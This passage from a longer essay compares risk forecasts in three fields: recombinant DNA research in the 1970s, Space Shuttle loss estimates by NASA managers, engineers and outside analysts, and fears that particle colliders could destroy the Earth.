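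*Science for the People*, an organisation of politically active scientists, sent the conference an open letter calling for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. Its signatories, who included Jonathan Beckwith, whose team had been the first to isolate a gene, did not believe molecular biologists could wisely regulate the work alone. An unnamed critic quoted in Time's *DOOMSDAY* made a similar objection, saying "the incendiaries formed their own fire brigade".

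Other prominent scientists joined them after the conference. Erwin Chargaff, whose measurements had helped reveal DNA's structure, objected to using a bacterium that lives in people. Robert Sinsheimer, head of biology at the California Institute of Technology, feared that moving genes between bacteria and higher organisms would breach a barrier that evolution had maintained. Harvard biologists George Wald and Ruth Hubbard opposed the university's plans for a new P3 laboratory. Most of these critics had relevant training but did no gene splicing themselves, so they were closer to outside experts than to insiders.

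Some of the critics' objections did not concern accident rates, so a good safety record could not answer them. In 1977 Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), said on television that the issue was "whether we should do this stuff in the first place". The critics also had a point about method. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* argued in 1977 that estimates of benefit and risk were largely speculative, and that scientists had an incentive to believe in the value of the technology they were helping to build.

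Several leading insiders noticed such an incentive in their own field. Berg, Watson and Singer each remarked that scientists tended to think their own experiments safe and other people's dangerous. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if they had threatened his own work. Grace points out that people also know more about their own experiments, so bias may not fully explain the pattern. Since almost all the experiments turned out harmless, scientists were more accurate about their own work, where they had the most to gain, than about other people's.

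### The Cambridge citizen panel

The dispute reached the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, in June 1976. Mayor Alfred Vellucci suggested that Harvard's proposed laboratory might produce an incurable disease or a monster. After two crowded hearings, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments requiring P3 or P4 containment, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. It also set up an advisory panel of residents, the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

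The board included a nun, an engineer, a community activist, a former city councillor and a public health nurse. One member was a doctor certified in infectious diseases, but most were generalists. They visited laboratories, watched a debate between Wald and the MIT biologist David Baltimore, and questioned experts from both sides. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, they heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours.

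In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing the research in P3 laboratories, under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. Laboratory technicians would sit on the oversight committees, and everyone doing the work would receive safety training. The council made nearly all of the recommendations law the following month, with Vellucci voting in favour. Wald praised the board's "sober judgement", and so did Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist on the opposite side of the debate.

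The generalists did well, allowing research that turned out to be safe several months before the expert workshop that persuaded many scientists. But they had learned the subject from the experts, so their judgment was not independent. The board also did not estimate the probability of an accident. It judged whether the precautions were adequate, and might have given the same advice whether it thought the chance was one in a thousand or one in a billion.

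### The shortage of numbers

Biologists produced almost no precise probabilities, while reactor analysts produced too many. The biologists had no failure rates to multiply, and nobody could say which hazard to estimate. Allan Campbell, a Stanford biologist, saw an "extremely minute chance" of catastrophe if genes for fixing nitrogen spread to new species. He thought that a few thousand extra cancer deaths from recombinant DNA would matter less by comparison. Campbell was comparing the size of possible harms, and did not predict that either would happen. Black's figure of five or ten deaths was also hypothetical.

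The closest thing to a risk calculation covered single steps in a possible accident. *Probability of establishing chimeric plasmids in natural populations of bacteria* (1977) gave formulas, with numerical examples, for the chance that a recombinant plasmid would escape from a disabled host and become established in wild bacteria. Even exact results would have covered only part of the risk, because they left out the chance that the plasmid carried something harmful.

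To cause an epidemic, a spliced bacterium would have to leave the laboratory, survive, compete with wild strains, spread between people and make them ill. Biologists could test most of these steps directly, by feeding bacteria to animals or deliberately trying to make them dangerous. General Electric had also relied on a chain of unlikely events when it put the chance of a failed reactor shutdown at one in 400 trillion, but its engineers could not run thousands of reactors to failure to check their assumptions.

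### The evidence that changed minds

In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease, epidemiology and bacterial genetics met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether K-12 could become dangerous. Sherwood Gorbach, who chaired the workshop, reported that they unanimously agreed it could not become an epidemic pathogen through the insertion of foreign DNA. They relied on three main findings: K-12 did not settle in the human gut, there was no evidence that it passed on plasmids that could not transfer themselves, and researchers who deliberately gave it known disease-causing genes had failed to produce a fully dangerous strain. The third finding was the most persuasive, because an accident was unlikely to produce what skilled researchers could not produce on purpose.

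The workshop's conclusions covered only one weakened strain and left open what might happen with other bacteria or with animal viruses as carriers.

The NIH also tested the fear about tumour viruses directly. Its scientists inserted DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into K-12. They used polyoma because very small doses infect mice, and infected mice produce antibodies that are easy to detect. In results published in 1979, mice that ate or were injected with bacteria carrying the viral DNA in a plasmid did not become infected. Some injected forms of the spliced DNA did cause infection, but far less readily than the virus itself. Fredrickson writes in a later memoir that the Asilomar restrictions "paradoxically hobbled" efforts to determine the actual risks.

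Berg had changed his mind by then. In September 1977 he sent Daniel Nathans, who had also signed the 1974 letter, four drafts of a public statement (Berg 1977), and he was still revising it in early 1978. According to Distillations, the later version mentioned more than 250 studies with "no indication of harm to humans or the environment". By the rule of three, 250 studies without an accident only show that the accident rate was probably below about 1.2% per study. That would have been very little reassurance without the Falmouth evidence about K-12.

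Politics also influenced the timing. By 1978, members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research, and Berg wanted to stop them. In the letter to Nathans, he wrote that if the legislation died, their statement might be unnecessary. He never published the statement, and no bill passed. A reader in 1978 would have had good reason to discount reassurance from scientists who were lobbying against regulation. The Falmouth specialists are more credible, because many of them studied infectious disease and had less to lose from rules on gene splicing.

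The NIH loosened its rules at the end of 1978, especially for work with *E. coli*. In January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern. Some of Asilomar's organisers then proposed making the remaining rules voluntary. Distillations reports that the rules became voluntary in 1981. But LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who later served on the NIH committee, writes in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the agency kept the rules and relaxed them further. Walters estimates that Asilomar and the NIH committee together delayed the research by two or three years at most.

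### Who was right

In 1995 Berg and Singer concluded that the people who had seen no risk at all were correct, after "literally millions" of experiments without a documented hazard to public health. By 2004 Berg was writing of hundreds of millions of experiments. Neither figure appears to come from a count, and the difference between them affects how much the record can prove. If each experiment had a one in a million chance of causing a noticeable public hazard, there would be about a 14% chance of seeing none in two million experiments. In 100 million experiments, about 100 hazards would be expected, and the chance of seeing none would be negligible. But if the risk were one in a billion, there would be a 90% chance of seeing no hazards even in 100 million experiments. The record therefore rules out a risk large enough to cause regular accidents, but cannot distinguish a tiny risk from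 none.

Biologists have done the great majority of the experiments Berg was counting without special containment, and no public hazard has appeared. They did the early experiments under the strictest rules, but by 1980 the NIH was funding more than 1,000 recombinant DNA projects, nearly all at the lowest level of concern. By 1995 most experiments were unregulated, and good high schools included them in their courses. Containment could explain the safe record of the first few years, but if it were the main reason the research was safe, accidents should have become more common once the precautions were dropped.

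The disabled *E. coli* depended on nutrients that they were not supposed to find outside a laboratory. Grace cites the Harvard geneticist George Church, whose group recently repeated some of the early tests and found that the bacteria could survive on the contents of broken wild *E. coli*, which are common in guts and sewers. The biological barrier was thus weaker than scientists had believed. It probably did reduce the number of survivors, but an escape of ordinary recombinant bacteria seems to have been harmless anyway.

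The reply is stronger for the most dangerous experiments, because the NIH never lifted controls on those. Berg himself made an exception for people who wanted to clone "really nasty things", who had to use special facilities. A safe record under containment cannot show that such work would be safe without it. Church also mentions a mousepox virus that became more deadly when researchers added a gene for an immune-system protein, which they had expected to make it milder. The virus was a danger to mice, not to people, but it showed that a well-meant experiment could accidentally produce a worse pathogen. "No risk at all" was therefore too strong as a general claim, though it was nearly right for the gene-splicing experiments that most laboratories wanted to do.

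Documented public hazard is also a narrow measure of harm. A few thousand extra cancers spread over many countries and years, as Campbell imagined, would be hard to notice, and counting outbreaks would not have found them. Nothing suggests that they occurred, and the Falmouth and polyoma results make them unlikely. The verdict also leaves out patients. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger died as a volunteer in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. His death was a failure of medical research rather than an escape from a laboratory, so it does not contradict Berg.

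Grace treats the fears as unsuccessful predictions, but doesn't fault the cautious scientists for acting on a small chance of catastrophe. If they privately thought the research was probably safe, she writes, their forecasts were fairly good, though not as good as those of people who put the risk even lower. She leaves open whether they should have known better in 1975, because today's scientists disagree. Some evidence suggests they could have. Davis's argument, Anderson and Smith's experiments and the working group's calculations were all available by the time of the conference, and two years later the Falmouth specialists settled the question for K-12 on similar grounds. But Davis had no data on most of the gene combinations in question, and checking delayed the research by only two or three years.

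Closeness to the technology did not predict how accurately people judged its risks. Davis, who had no gene-splicing programme to protect but knew bacteria very well, was among the most accurate. Watson, who had a large stake, was also right. Berg and Singer had similar stakes but were too cautious. Outside experts such as Chargaff and Sinsheimer were also too cautious, and probably further off. Knowing how microbes live and spread helped more than knowing how to splice genes, but it did not always lead to accurate judgments. For example, Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, responded to the 1974 letter with a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter restrictions. He later developed disabled strains to make the work safer.

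The conference's warning about biological weapons has held up better than its others. The organisers had excluded the subject from the agenda, partly because they felt that scientists could do little about it, but the working group on plasmids wrote that military use was perhaps the greatest potential hazard and urged governments to ban it by treaty. After the Soviet Union fell, it emerged that its weapons programme had used recombinant DNA to engineer bacteria and viruses. The working group had correctly foreseen that a government would try this, though the technique may have added little to the danger. Baltimore, one of the organisers, told Grace that anyone wanting a biological weapon would still do better to start with a natural organism.

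## Space Shuttle failure estimates by managers, engineers and outside analysts

The Space Shuttle, the reusable spacecraft that carried NASA's astronauts from 1981 to 2011, has a much shorter record than gene splicing, but it includes failures. NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times and lost two vehicles and their crews, or about one flight in 68. Challenger broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, on the 25th flight, and Columbia broke up on re-entry in 2003, on the 113th. Estimates of the risk had ranged from one in 35 to one in 100,000 per flight, far enough apart for 135 flights to test them.

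### The slips of paper at Marshall

The space shuttle Challenger was destroyed after hot gas leaked through a joint in one of its solid-fuel boosters and burned into the fuel tank. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a vehicle and its crew ranged from roughly one in 100 to one in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the very low ones.

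In a lecture the next year, Feynman (1987) described collecting some of these estimates. At NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center he gave slips of paper to three engineers and a manager, Mr Lovingood, and asked each to write down the chance that the engines would cause a flight to fail. The engineers all wrote about one in 200 (the appendix gives one in 300). Lovingood wrote that the chance could not be quantified. When Feynman pressed him, he said he was 100 percent confident, "minus epsilon", and put epsilon at one in 100,000.

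The appendix's other figures for the engines show that engineers also disagreed with each other. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, estimated one in 10,000, over 30 times lower than the estimate by engineers at Marshall. An independent engineer who consulted for NASA thought one or two in 100 reasonable. Feynman calculated roughly from the engines' record of about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running. Only three came in the second half, so he guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one surprise. At about 500 seconds of running per mission, that gives one in 500 per engine per mission. He thought the chance of mission failure was at least that high, even before he added the known problems that engineers had not solved.

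The engineers' estimate of one in 100 for the whole vehicle is therefore less well supported than its fame suggests. The slips covered only the engines, and only three engineers filled them in. They answered after Challenger, knowing that one of 25 Shuttle flights had been lost, so their answers were not pure forecasts. Lovingood also knew this, but he still gave one in 100,000.

### Why Feynman rejected the managers' argument

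Feynman pointed out that at a failure rate of one in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. In a February 1985 document, NASA argued that failure rates from uncrewed rockets did not apply, because the Shuttle carried people and so its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be. In the same document, NASA preferred engineering judgment to numerical probabilities and cited the high success rate of past crewed flights. Feynman objected that NASA was appealing to history to show that the risk was low while refusing to use history to measure it. Engineering judgment could not explain the low figure either, because the engineers judged the risk to be much higher.

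Feynman's main evidence was that the hardware had not behaved as its designers expected. On several earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints. The gas had eaten only a third of the way through the ring's radius, and a ring in a test had failed only after a cut one full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. The bridge has no safety factor, because its designers did not intend the beam to crack at all. Officials also relied on an erosion formula fitted to data in which some points were twice the fitted value and others half of it.

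The 24 successful flights before the Challenger accident were weak evidence for the managers' risk estimate of one in 100,000 over the engineers' one in 100. The chance of 24 successes in a row was almost 100% at the managers' estimate and 79% at the engineers', so the successes favoured the managers' estimate by less than 1.3 to one. The loss of the 25th flight favoured the engineers' estimate by about 1,000 to one. *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001) cites an analysis showing that partial failures on the earlier flights could have pointed to a much higher risk before the accident.

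Feynman found slipping standards in some parts of NASA, but he saw no sign of them in the team that wrote the Shuttle's flight software. A separate group tested that software as a suspicious customer would.

### Estimates from earlier rockets

Outside analysts had already estimated the risk, partly because NASA planned to launch spacecraft carrying plutonium. In 1983 Teledyne Energy Systems reported to the US Air Force that a booster would fail about once in 35 Shuttle launches. Teledyne drew on the failure rates of solid rockets in Air Force, Navy and NASA missile programmes, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Mass. Rep. Demands Explanation on Booster*, which relayed a Boston Globe story. Teledyne named booster failure as the most likely of 14 possible causes of a lost Shuttle, and said more optimistic estimates had "no quantitative justification at all".

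Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, used the same kind of record to decide whether the Shuttle should carry explosive charges so that ground controllers could destroy it if it headed for a city. Of nearly 2,900 solid rockets, 121 had failed, or about one in 24. Feynman's appendix allows for the fact that new rockets fail more often, and suggests a rate of one in 50 for mature designs. It adds that special care might bring the rate below one in 100, but that one in 1,000 was probably not achievable. Since each Shuttle had two boosters, the risk per flight was double the risk per rocket. Ullian put the chance of danger at about one in 100, enough to justify the charges. NASA's senior managers told him that the Shuttle was too safe to need them.

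A federal panel that reviewed nuclear launches estimated one booster failure in 1,000. The panel included a NASA representative and relied on three risk analysts who had studied 1,903 earlier solid-rocket launches. Its estimate was about 40 times lower than Ullian's raw rate, so the panel presumably already assumed that the Shuttle's boosters were much better than older ones. NASA still disagreed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed*, the panel's Pentagon member told Congress that "we couldn't stretch the historical data" to reach one in 100,000. The dispute was unresolved when Challenger exploded.

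NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told Congress that he mistrusted the calculations because they ignored advances in rocket design and the extra safety margins of crewed rockets. He also recalled that NASA had tried such estimates for the Apollo Moon missions, but that the results were "so pessimistic that we threw away the study". Paté-Cornell and Dillon explain that the Apollo analysts had used cautious values for each subsystem, which made the combined risk far too high. When the missions went well, the error discredited the whole method. A paper in NASA's archive, *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, says instead that the agency stopped the analysis to avoid public concern. Either way, the overly pessimistic Apollo estimate helped make NASA receptive to an optimistic one that was even less accurate.

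Silveira described one in 100,000 as a "design objective". The figure seems to have been a target that people later quoted as an estimate, like Compton's three in a million and the reactor committee's one in a million. Paté-Cornell and Dillon report that people at NASA often casually quoted figures of one in 100,000 or one in a million, sometimes for a subsystem and sometimes for a whole mission.

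The target also affected estimates that looked independent. In some early studies, NASA required outside analysts to use the opinions of its own experts as data, and those experts put the risk of a booster failure at one in 100,000 per flight. The resulting estimates for the whole vehicle were around one in several thousand. Because the analysts had to take the most important number from NASA, hiring them could not correct the agency's optimism.

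### NASA's later assessments

After Challenger, NASA made more use of probabilistic risk assessment, a method developed by reactor analysts. An independent study for the launch of the Galileo spacecraft, which carried plutonium, put the chance of a serious failure during ascent at about one in 78. In 1989, NASA put the risk at between one in 80 and one in 800, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Building Another Space Shuttle Favored in Congressional Report* (1989). Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated that it was between one in 33 and one in 100.

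Later estimates were lower. The New York Times reports that in 1995 a consultant gave NASA a figure of one in 145, and *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) lists a 1998 assessment of one in 234. In 2003 a piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank punctured Columbia's wing during launch, and the crew died on re-entry. A study for NASA in the early 1990s had already noted that debris, probably from the tank's insulation, had knocked out a tile on the heat shield. Paté-Cornell and Dillon warned in 2001 that analysts could miss connections like this because different NASA centres managed the tank and the tiles.

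NASA raised its estimate of the risk after Columbia, and a spokesman told The New York Times (2005) that the agency now understood the craft better. In *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, Hamlin, Canga and colleagues put the risk at one in 85, with a range from one in 59 to one in 123. They noted that this agreed well with the record at the time, two losses in 129 flights. The agreement is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because NASA built the model after both accidents and with their causes in mind.

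NASA also applied its newer model to the early flights and got much higher risks than anyone had estimated at the time. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, relays a newspaper's summary that gave one in 9 for each of the first nine missions and one in 10 for the next 16. (Benjamin and colleagues show one in 12 for the first flight.) By 2011 the risk had fallen to one in 90. According to Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, it barely fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had addressed its main causes, and fell substantially only after accidents had exposed them. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam, debris strikes became more common and the total risk rose by about 80%.

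These hindsight figures may be too high, since they imply about 2.6 losses in the first 25 flights and only a 25% chance of one or none. Benjamin and colleagues calculate that a detailed assessment before Challenger, using only the risks then understood, would have given a risk of about one in 50. That is about five times too low, but 2,000 times the managers' figure. The Shuttle programme manager, John Shannon, therefore went too far in saying that "there was no way to know at the time".

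### Two losses in 135 flights

If an estimate gives a risk of p per flight, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights is

1 − (1 − p)¹³⁵ − 135 × p × (1 − p)¹³⁴

The last column of the table gives the chance of exactly two losses, because the chance of two or more keeps rising as estimates get more pessimistic. An estimate that every second Shuttle would explode would score almost 100% on that measure.

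| Estimate per flight | Who gave it | Two or more losses | Exactly two losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 35 | Teledyne, 1983 (boosters only) | 90% | 16% |
| 1 in 78 | Galileo study, after Challenger (ascent only) | 52% | 27% |
| 1 in 100 | Engineers, as reported by Feynman, 1986 | 39% | 24% |
| 1 in 145 | NASA's consultant, 1995 | 24% | 17% |
| 1 in 234 | NASA assessment, 1998 | 11% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Nuclear safety panel, before Challenger (boosters only) | 0.8% | 0.8% |
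| 1 in 100,000 | NASA managers | 1 in 1.1 million | 1 in 1.1 million |

The managers' figure of one in 100,000 was far too low, even if it applied separately to each booster and to the engines. The total risk would then be three in 100,000 per flight, and the chance of two or more losses would still be only about one in 120,000. The engineers gave their figure of one in 100 after the first accident, so a stricter test counts only the 110 flights that followed. One loss in those flights was still more than 300 times as probable under the engineers' figure as under the managers'. Two losses were about equally probable under the estimates between one in 35 and one in 145, so the record is not enough to choose among them.

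Teledyne's figure covered only boosters, and a booster destroyed only one Shuttle, so the figure needs a separate check. At one in 35 per flight, the chance of at least one booster failure by the 25th flight was 52%, against 2.5% on the nuclear panel's figure. NASA then redesigned the boosters, and none failed in the next 110 flights. If each booster had still had a one in 100 chance of failing, the chance of no failures in those flights would have been only 11%. So the older rockets were a good guide to the original boosters but probably too pessimistic for the redesigned ones.

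### Role, base rates and novelty

Marshall's managers and engineers disagreed even though they worked for the same agency and had access to the same test results, so role seems to have mattered more than being an insider or outsider. According to Feynman, a manager named Lund at Morton Thiokol, the booster manufacturer, changed his mind about launching Challenger after someone told him to put on his "management hat" instead of his engineering one. Feynman could not tell whether NASA's managers exaggerated the Shuttle's safety to protect their funding or sincerely believed their figure because engineers' worries did not reach them. The Rocketdyne engineers' estimate of one in 10,000 is a reason not to conclude that engineers are generally well calibrated.

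The record also supports starting from the failure rate of similar machines, even when engineers have good reasons to expect better. Silveira was right that a crewed vehicle would be safer than an ordinary rocket. Benjamin and colleagues count 390 failures in 4,378 launches worldwide between 1957 and 1999, or one in 11, and the Shuttle's failure rate was about six times lower. But NASA's target required a rate about 9,000 times lower, and nobody had shown that extra inspections and wider margins could achieve that.

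Such a starting point existed because the hazard was less novel than atmospheric ignition, a reactor meltdown or an epidemic from spliced genes. The Shuttle was a new design, but engineers had watched thousands of rockets fly and more than a hundred solid-fuel ones fail. They also knew that new rockets fail more often. The United States, for example, lost five of its first ten Thor rockets. People disagreed about how far the Shuttle differed from earlier rockets, and NASA flew it often enough to find out. The physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere in 1942 had no earlier cases to count, and they could not have learned from a failure.

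## Whether particle colliders could destroy the Earth

Particle physicists have faced a question much like the one about igniting the atmosphere. A collider drives two beams of particles into each other at nearly the speed of light so that physicists can study what the collisions produce. Some people feared that one of the products might destroy the planet. They raised the alarm before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened in 2000 at Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, and again before CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, switched on the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in 2008. As in 1942, there were no earlier disasters from which to estimate the risk, but similar collisions had been happening in nature for billions of years.

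### Strangelets, vacuum decay and black holes

Ordinary atomic nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, up and down. Some theorists have speculated that matter containing many strange quarks, a heavier kind, would be more stable. A strangelet is a hypothetical speck of this strange matter. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, lists four things that must be true for a strangelet to be dangerous. Strange matter must be stable, very small lumps of it must last long enough to do harm, a collision must be able to make such a lump, and the lump must be negatively charged. Nuclei are positive, so a positive strangelet would repel them and remain harmless as the nucleus of an unusual atom. A negative one would attract and absorb a nucleus, pick up electrons until it was negative again, and absorb another. If nothing stopped this growth, the Earth would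 become a ball at most a few hundred metres wide.

Empty space may be able to exist in more than one state, roughly as water can be liquid or ice. If its current state does not have the lowest possible energy, a violent enough collision might create a bubble of a lower-energy state. In this process, called vacuum decay, the bubble would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

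The third fear was that a collider would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth from inside. Under Einstein's theory of gravity, no collider could make one, and Jaffe and colleagues calculated that RHIC would fall short by a factor of about 10²², even on generous assumptions. But some theories propose extra dimensions of space in which gravity becomes much stronger at tiny distances, and if they are right, the LHC might produce microscopic black holes. Physicists expect these to vanish almost instantly, because Stephen Hawking showed in the 1970s that black holes should radiate their energy away. No experiment has been sensitive enough to detect this radiation directly. For a disaster to happen, Hawking's widely accepted prediction would have to be wrong, and the black hole would have to stay inside the Earth and grow quickly.

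### Who raised the alarm

Physicists had worried about their own experiments long before the public did. Kapusta (2008), in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, recalls that in 1974 two theorists suggested that squeezed nuclear matter might settle into a denser, more stable form. The Bevalac, an accelerator at Berkeley, was about to squeeze nuclei, and a few physicists asked whether the new matter could grow until it consumed the Earth. A committee met behind closed doors and reported in May 1979, after the first experiments with light nuclei but before the laboratory began accelerating uranium. Its one-page report found no cause for alarm. Kapusta later asked the laboratory for a copy, but the director's office could not find one.

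The RHIC controversy began when a reader, Walter Wagner, wrote to *Scientific American* to ask whether the collider might create black holes. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009), a legal study of the controversy, describes how the physicist Frank Wilczek tried to reassure readers in the July 1999 issue. Wilczek dismissed black holes but mentioned strangelets as a "speculative but quite respectable possibility", and although he called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", the press picked up the idea.

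Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked the physicists Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Wilczek himself for a report. Busza was leading one of the experiments at the new collider, so this was at least partly a review by insiders. The panel finished in September 1999 and saw no reason to delay the collider. Three theorists at CERN published a separate analysis that also found RHIC safe. Johnson points out that CERN was planning similar collisions, so it too had an interest in the answer.

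Johnson quotes Francesco Calogero, a theoretical physicist in Rome who had no part in the project, complaining in 2000 that most of his colleagues who discussed the risk seemed more concerned with public relations than with complete objectivity. Physicists did have something to fear from the public. In a 2008 talk, Michelangelo Mangano, a CERN physicist who worked on its safety review, said that most of the laboratory's member governments were "desperately waiting for the right opportunity to shut down the place".

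In March 2008 Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop work on the LHC. Opponents in the litigation cited strangelets, black holes and vacuum decay, along with less common ideas such as an explosion of the helium that cools the collider's magnets. The European Court of Human Rights refused a similar emergency request that August, and the Hawaii court dismissed the case in September for lack of jurisdiction, but neither court ruled on the physics.

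### The evidence from cosmic rays

Cosmic rays are particles, mostly protons and heavier nuclei, that travel through space at very high energies and constantly strike the Earth, the Moon and the stars. If a collision at a given energy could destroy a planet, cosmic rays should already have destroyed many planets.

Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, estimated for CERN how many cosmic-ray collisions have matched the energy of LHC collisions. A cosmic ray hitting a stationary proton needs about 10¹⁷ electronvolts to do so. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ such rays strike each square centimetre of the Earth every second, which gives more than 3 × 10²² collisions over the Earth's whole surface in 4.5 billion years. About 10¹⁷ collisions were expected in each of the LHC's two main detectors over their lifetimes, so the Earth has already undergone the equivalent of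 roughly 100,000 LHC programmes. The equivalent figure is about a billion for the Sun and 10³¹ for the visible universe.

The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than these totals suggest. By the rule of three, 100,000 harmless programmes support only an upper bound of about 3 in 100,000 on the chance that one more would cause a disaster. A far lower bound requires evidence from the survival of the Sun and other stars.

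### Why slow products are different

The Earth could have survived cosmic rays and still be vulnerable to a collider, because collider debris can move much more slowly. When a cosmic ray hits a nucleus at rest, the debris keeps moving forward at close to the speed of light. In a collider, two beams of equal energy meet head-on, so some of the debris may be almost at rest. A fast strangelet would probably break up when it hit the next nucleus, while a slow one might come to rest intact and start to grow. A fast black hole with no electric charge could pass straight through the Earth, while a slow one might be trapped.

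This problem does not affect vacuum decay, because a bubble would spread at the speed of light however fast the original collision was moving. Jaffe and colleagues estimated that about 10⁴⁷ collisions of iron nuclei at RHIC's energies have occurred in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, which gives a bound of 2 in 10³⁶ on the chance that it would trigger vacuum decay.

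The two 1999 reviews accounted for slow-moving strangelets in different ways. The Brookhaven panel used the Moon, which has no atmosphere and has iron in its surface. Iron nuclei from space have struck iron nuclei there about 10²⁸ times. The panel cautiously assumed that one in a million strangelets would emerge slowly enough to survive, which left the equivalent of 10²² tests. Since the Moon has not turned into strange matter, the chance of a dangerous strangelet is probably no more than about 1 in 10²² per collision. Multiplying this by RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions over ten years gives a bound of 2 in 100 billion.

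Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, assumed the worst case, in which collisions make strangelets only at rest relative to the colliding pair. None would then survive on the Moon, so they looked instead at rare head-on collisions between two cosmic rays in deep space, which can leave slow debris just as a collider does. Any strangelets would drift in the gas between the stars until a new star swept them up, and would then destroy it in an explosion like a supernova. Astronomers see no more than about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy. Dar and colleagues allowed strangelets to account for half as many again, which limits the chance of making one to 1 in 10¹⁹ per collision. This limits the risk from RHIC to 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ (2 in 100 million) over ten years.

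This bound also had a gap. Jaffe and colleagues noted that a strangelet might last longer than a ten-millionth of a second, which is long enough to come to rest in a laboratory and start growing, but decay long before a star could form around it. Deep space would then contain no trace of the danger. They thanked the physicist Adrian Kent and Wagner, the critic whose letter had started the controversy, for correspondence on this point. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found several more gaps in the bounds, but noted that none weakened the theoretical case against dangerous strangelets.

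The Brookhaven panel conceded that observation alone could not provide a wholly satisfactory limit on the risk. But it argued that anyone willing to assume unusual enough physics could get around any limit, and that doing so does not make a strangelet more likely. This is a good answer if the theory of strangelets is sound, but Dar and colleagues had used evidence from stars because they did not think theory could settle the question.

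### The 2008 reviews

The LHC would collide lead nuclei at about 30 times RHIC's energy. Dar and colleagues had calculated that their safety margin would be about 53,000 times smaller at the LHC, which implies an upper bound on the risk of catastrophe of only about one in 1,000 over ten years. They recommended finding a better argument.

By 2008, Ellis and colleagues, five reviewers of whom four worked at CERN, could use eight years of measurements from RHIC. Its collisions behaved like a furnace at about 1.6 trillion degrees, and the reviewers compared making a strangelet there to making an ice cube in a furnace. The particles also emerged with a spread of speeds at least as wide as the Brookhaven panel had assumed, which supported the argument from the Moon's survival. A strangelet needs a dense supply of protons and neutrons to form, and that density falls as the collision energy rises,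 so the higher-energy LHC should be less likely than RHIC to produce one.

The risk from black holes needed further analysis because the reasons for dismissing it had changed. In 1999 Wilczek argued that RHIC could not make black holes. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), advances in string theory later undermined his assumptions. Physicists then argued that any black holes would evaporate through Hawking radiation, but some of them also proposed using the LHC to test whether Hawking radiation exists. Critics asked what would happen if it did not.

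Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, answered in three stages. First, they argued, without relying on Hawking's original calculation, that microscopic black holes should decay. In quantum theory, a heavy object breaks up into lighter ones unless a conservation law prevents it, and they knew of none that would stop a black hole made from ordinary particles from decaying.

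Giddings and Mangano next supposed that black holes were stable. Most would form from charged quarks and so start with an electric charge, and ordinary electrical forces would slow them down. The Earth would stop the lighter ones that cosmic rays produced, and the Sun would stop the heavier ones. Both have survived, so the danger was limited to black holes that lost their charge but did not decay. They thought this combination very unlikely, because similar physical principles govern loss of charge and decay.

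Finally, Giddings and Mangano supposed that a neutral black hole was trapped in the Earth. How fast it would grow depends on the distance below which gravity becomes unusually strong. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres (billionths of a metre), the black hole would grow too slowly to matter before the Sun dies. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes from cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs, the dense remains of stars like the Sun, which can stop even neutral black holes. Yet astronomers observe white dwarfs more than a billion years old. At least one of these arguments covers every possible distance, and both cover distances between 1.5 and 20 nanometres. To avoid understating the danger, Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest plausible growth in the Earth and the slowest in white dwarfs.

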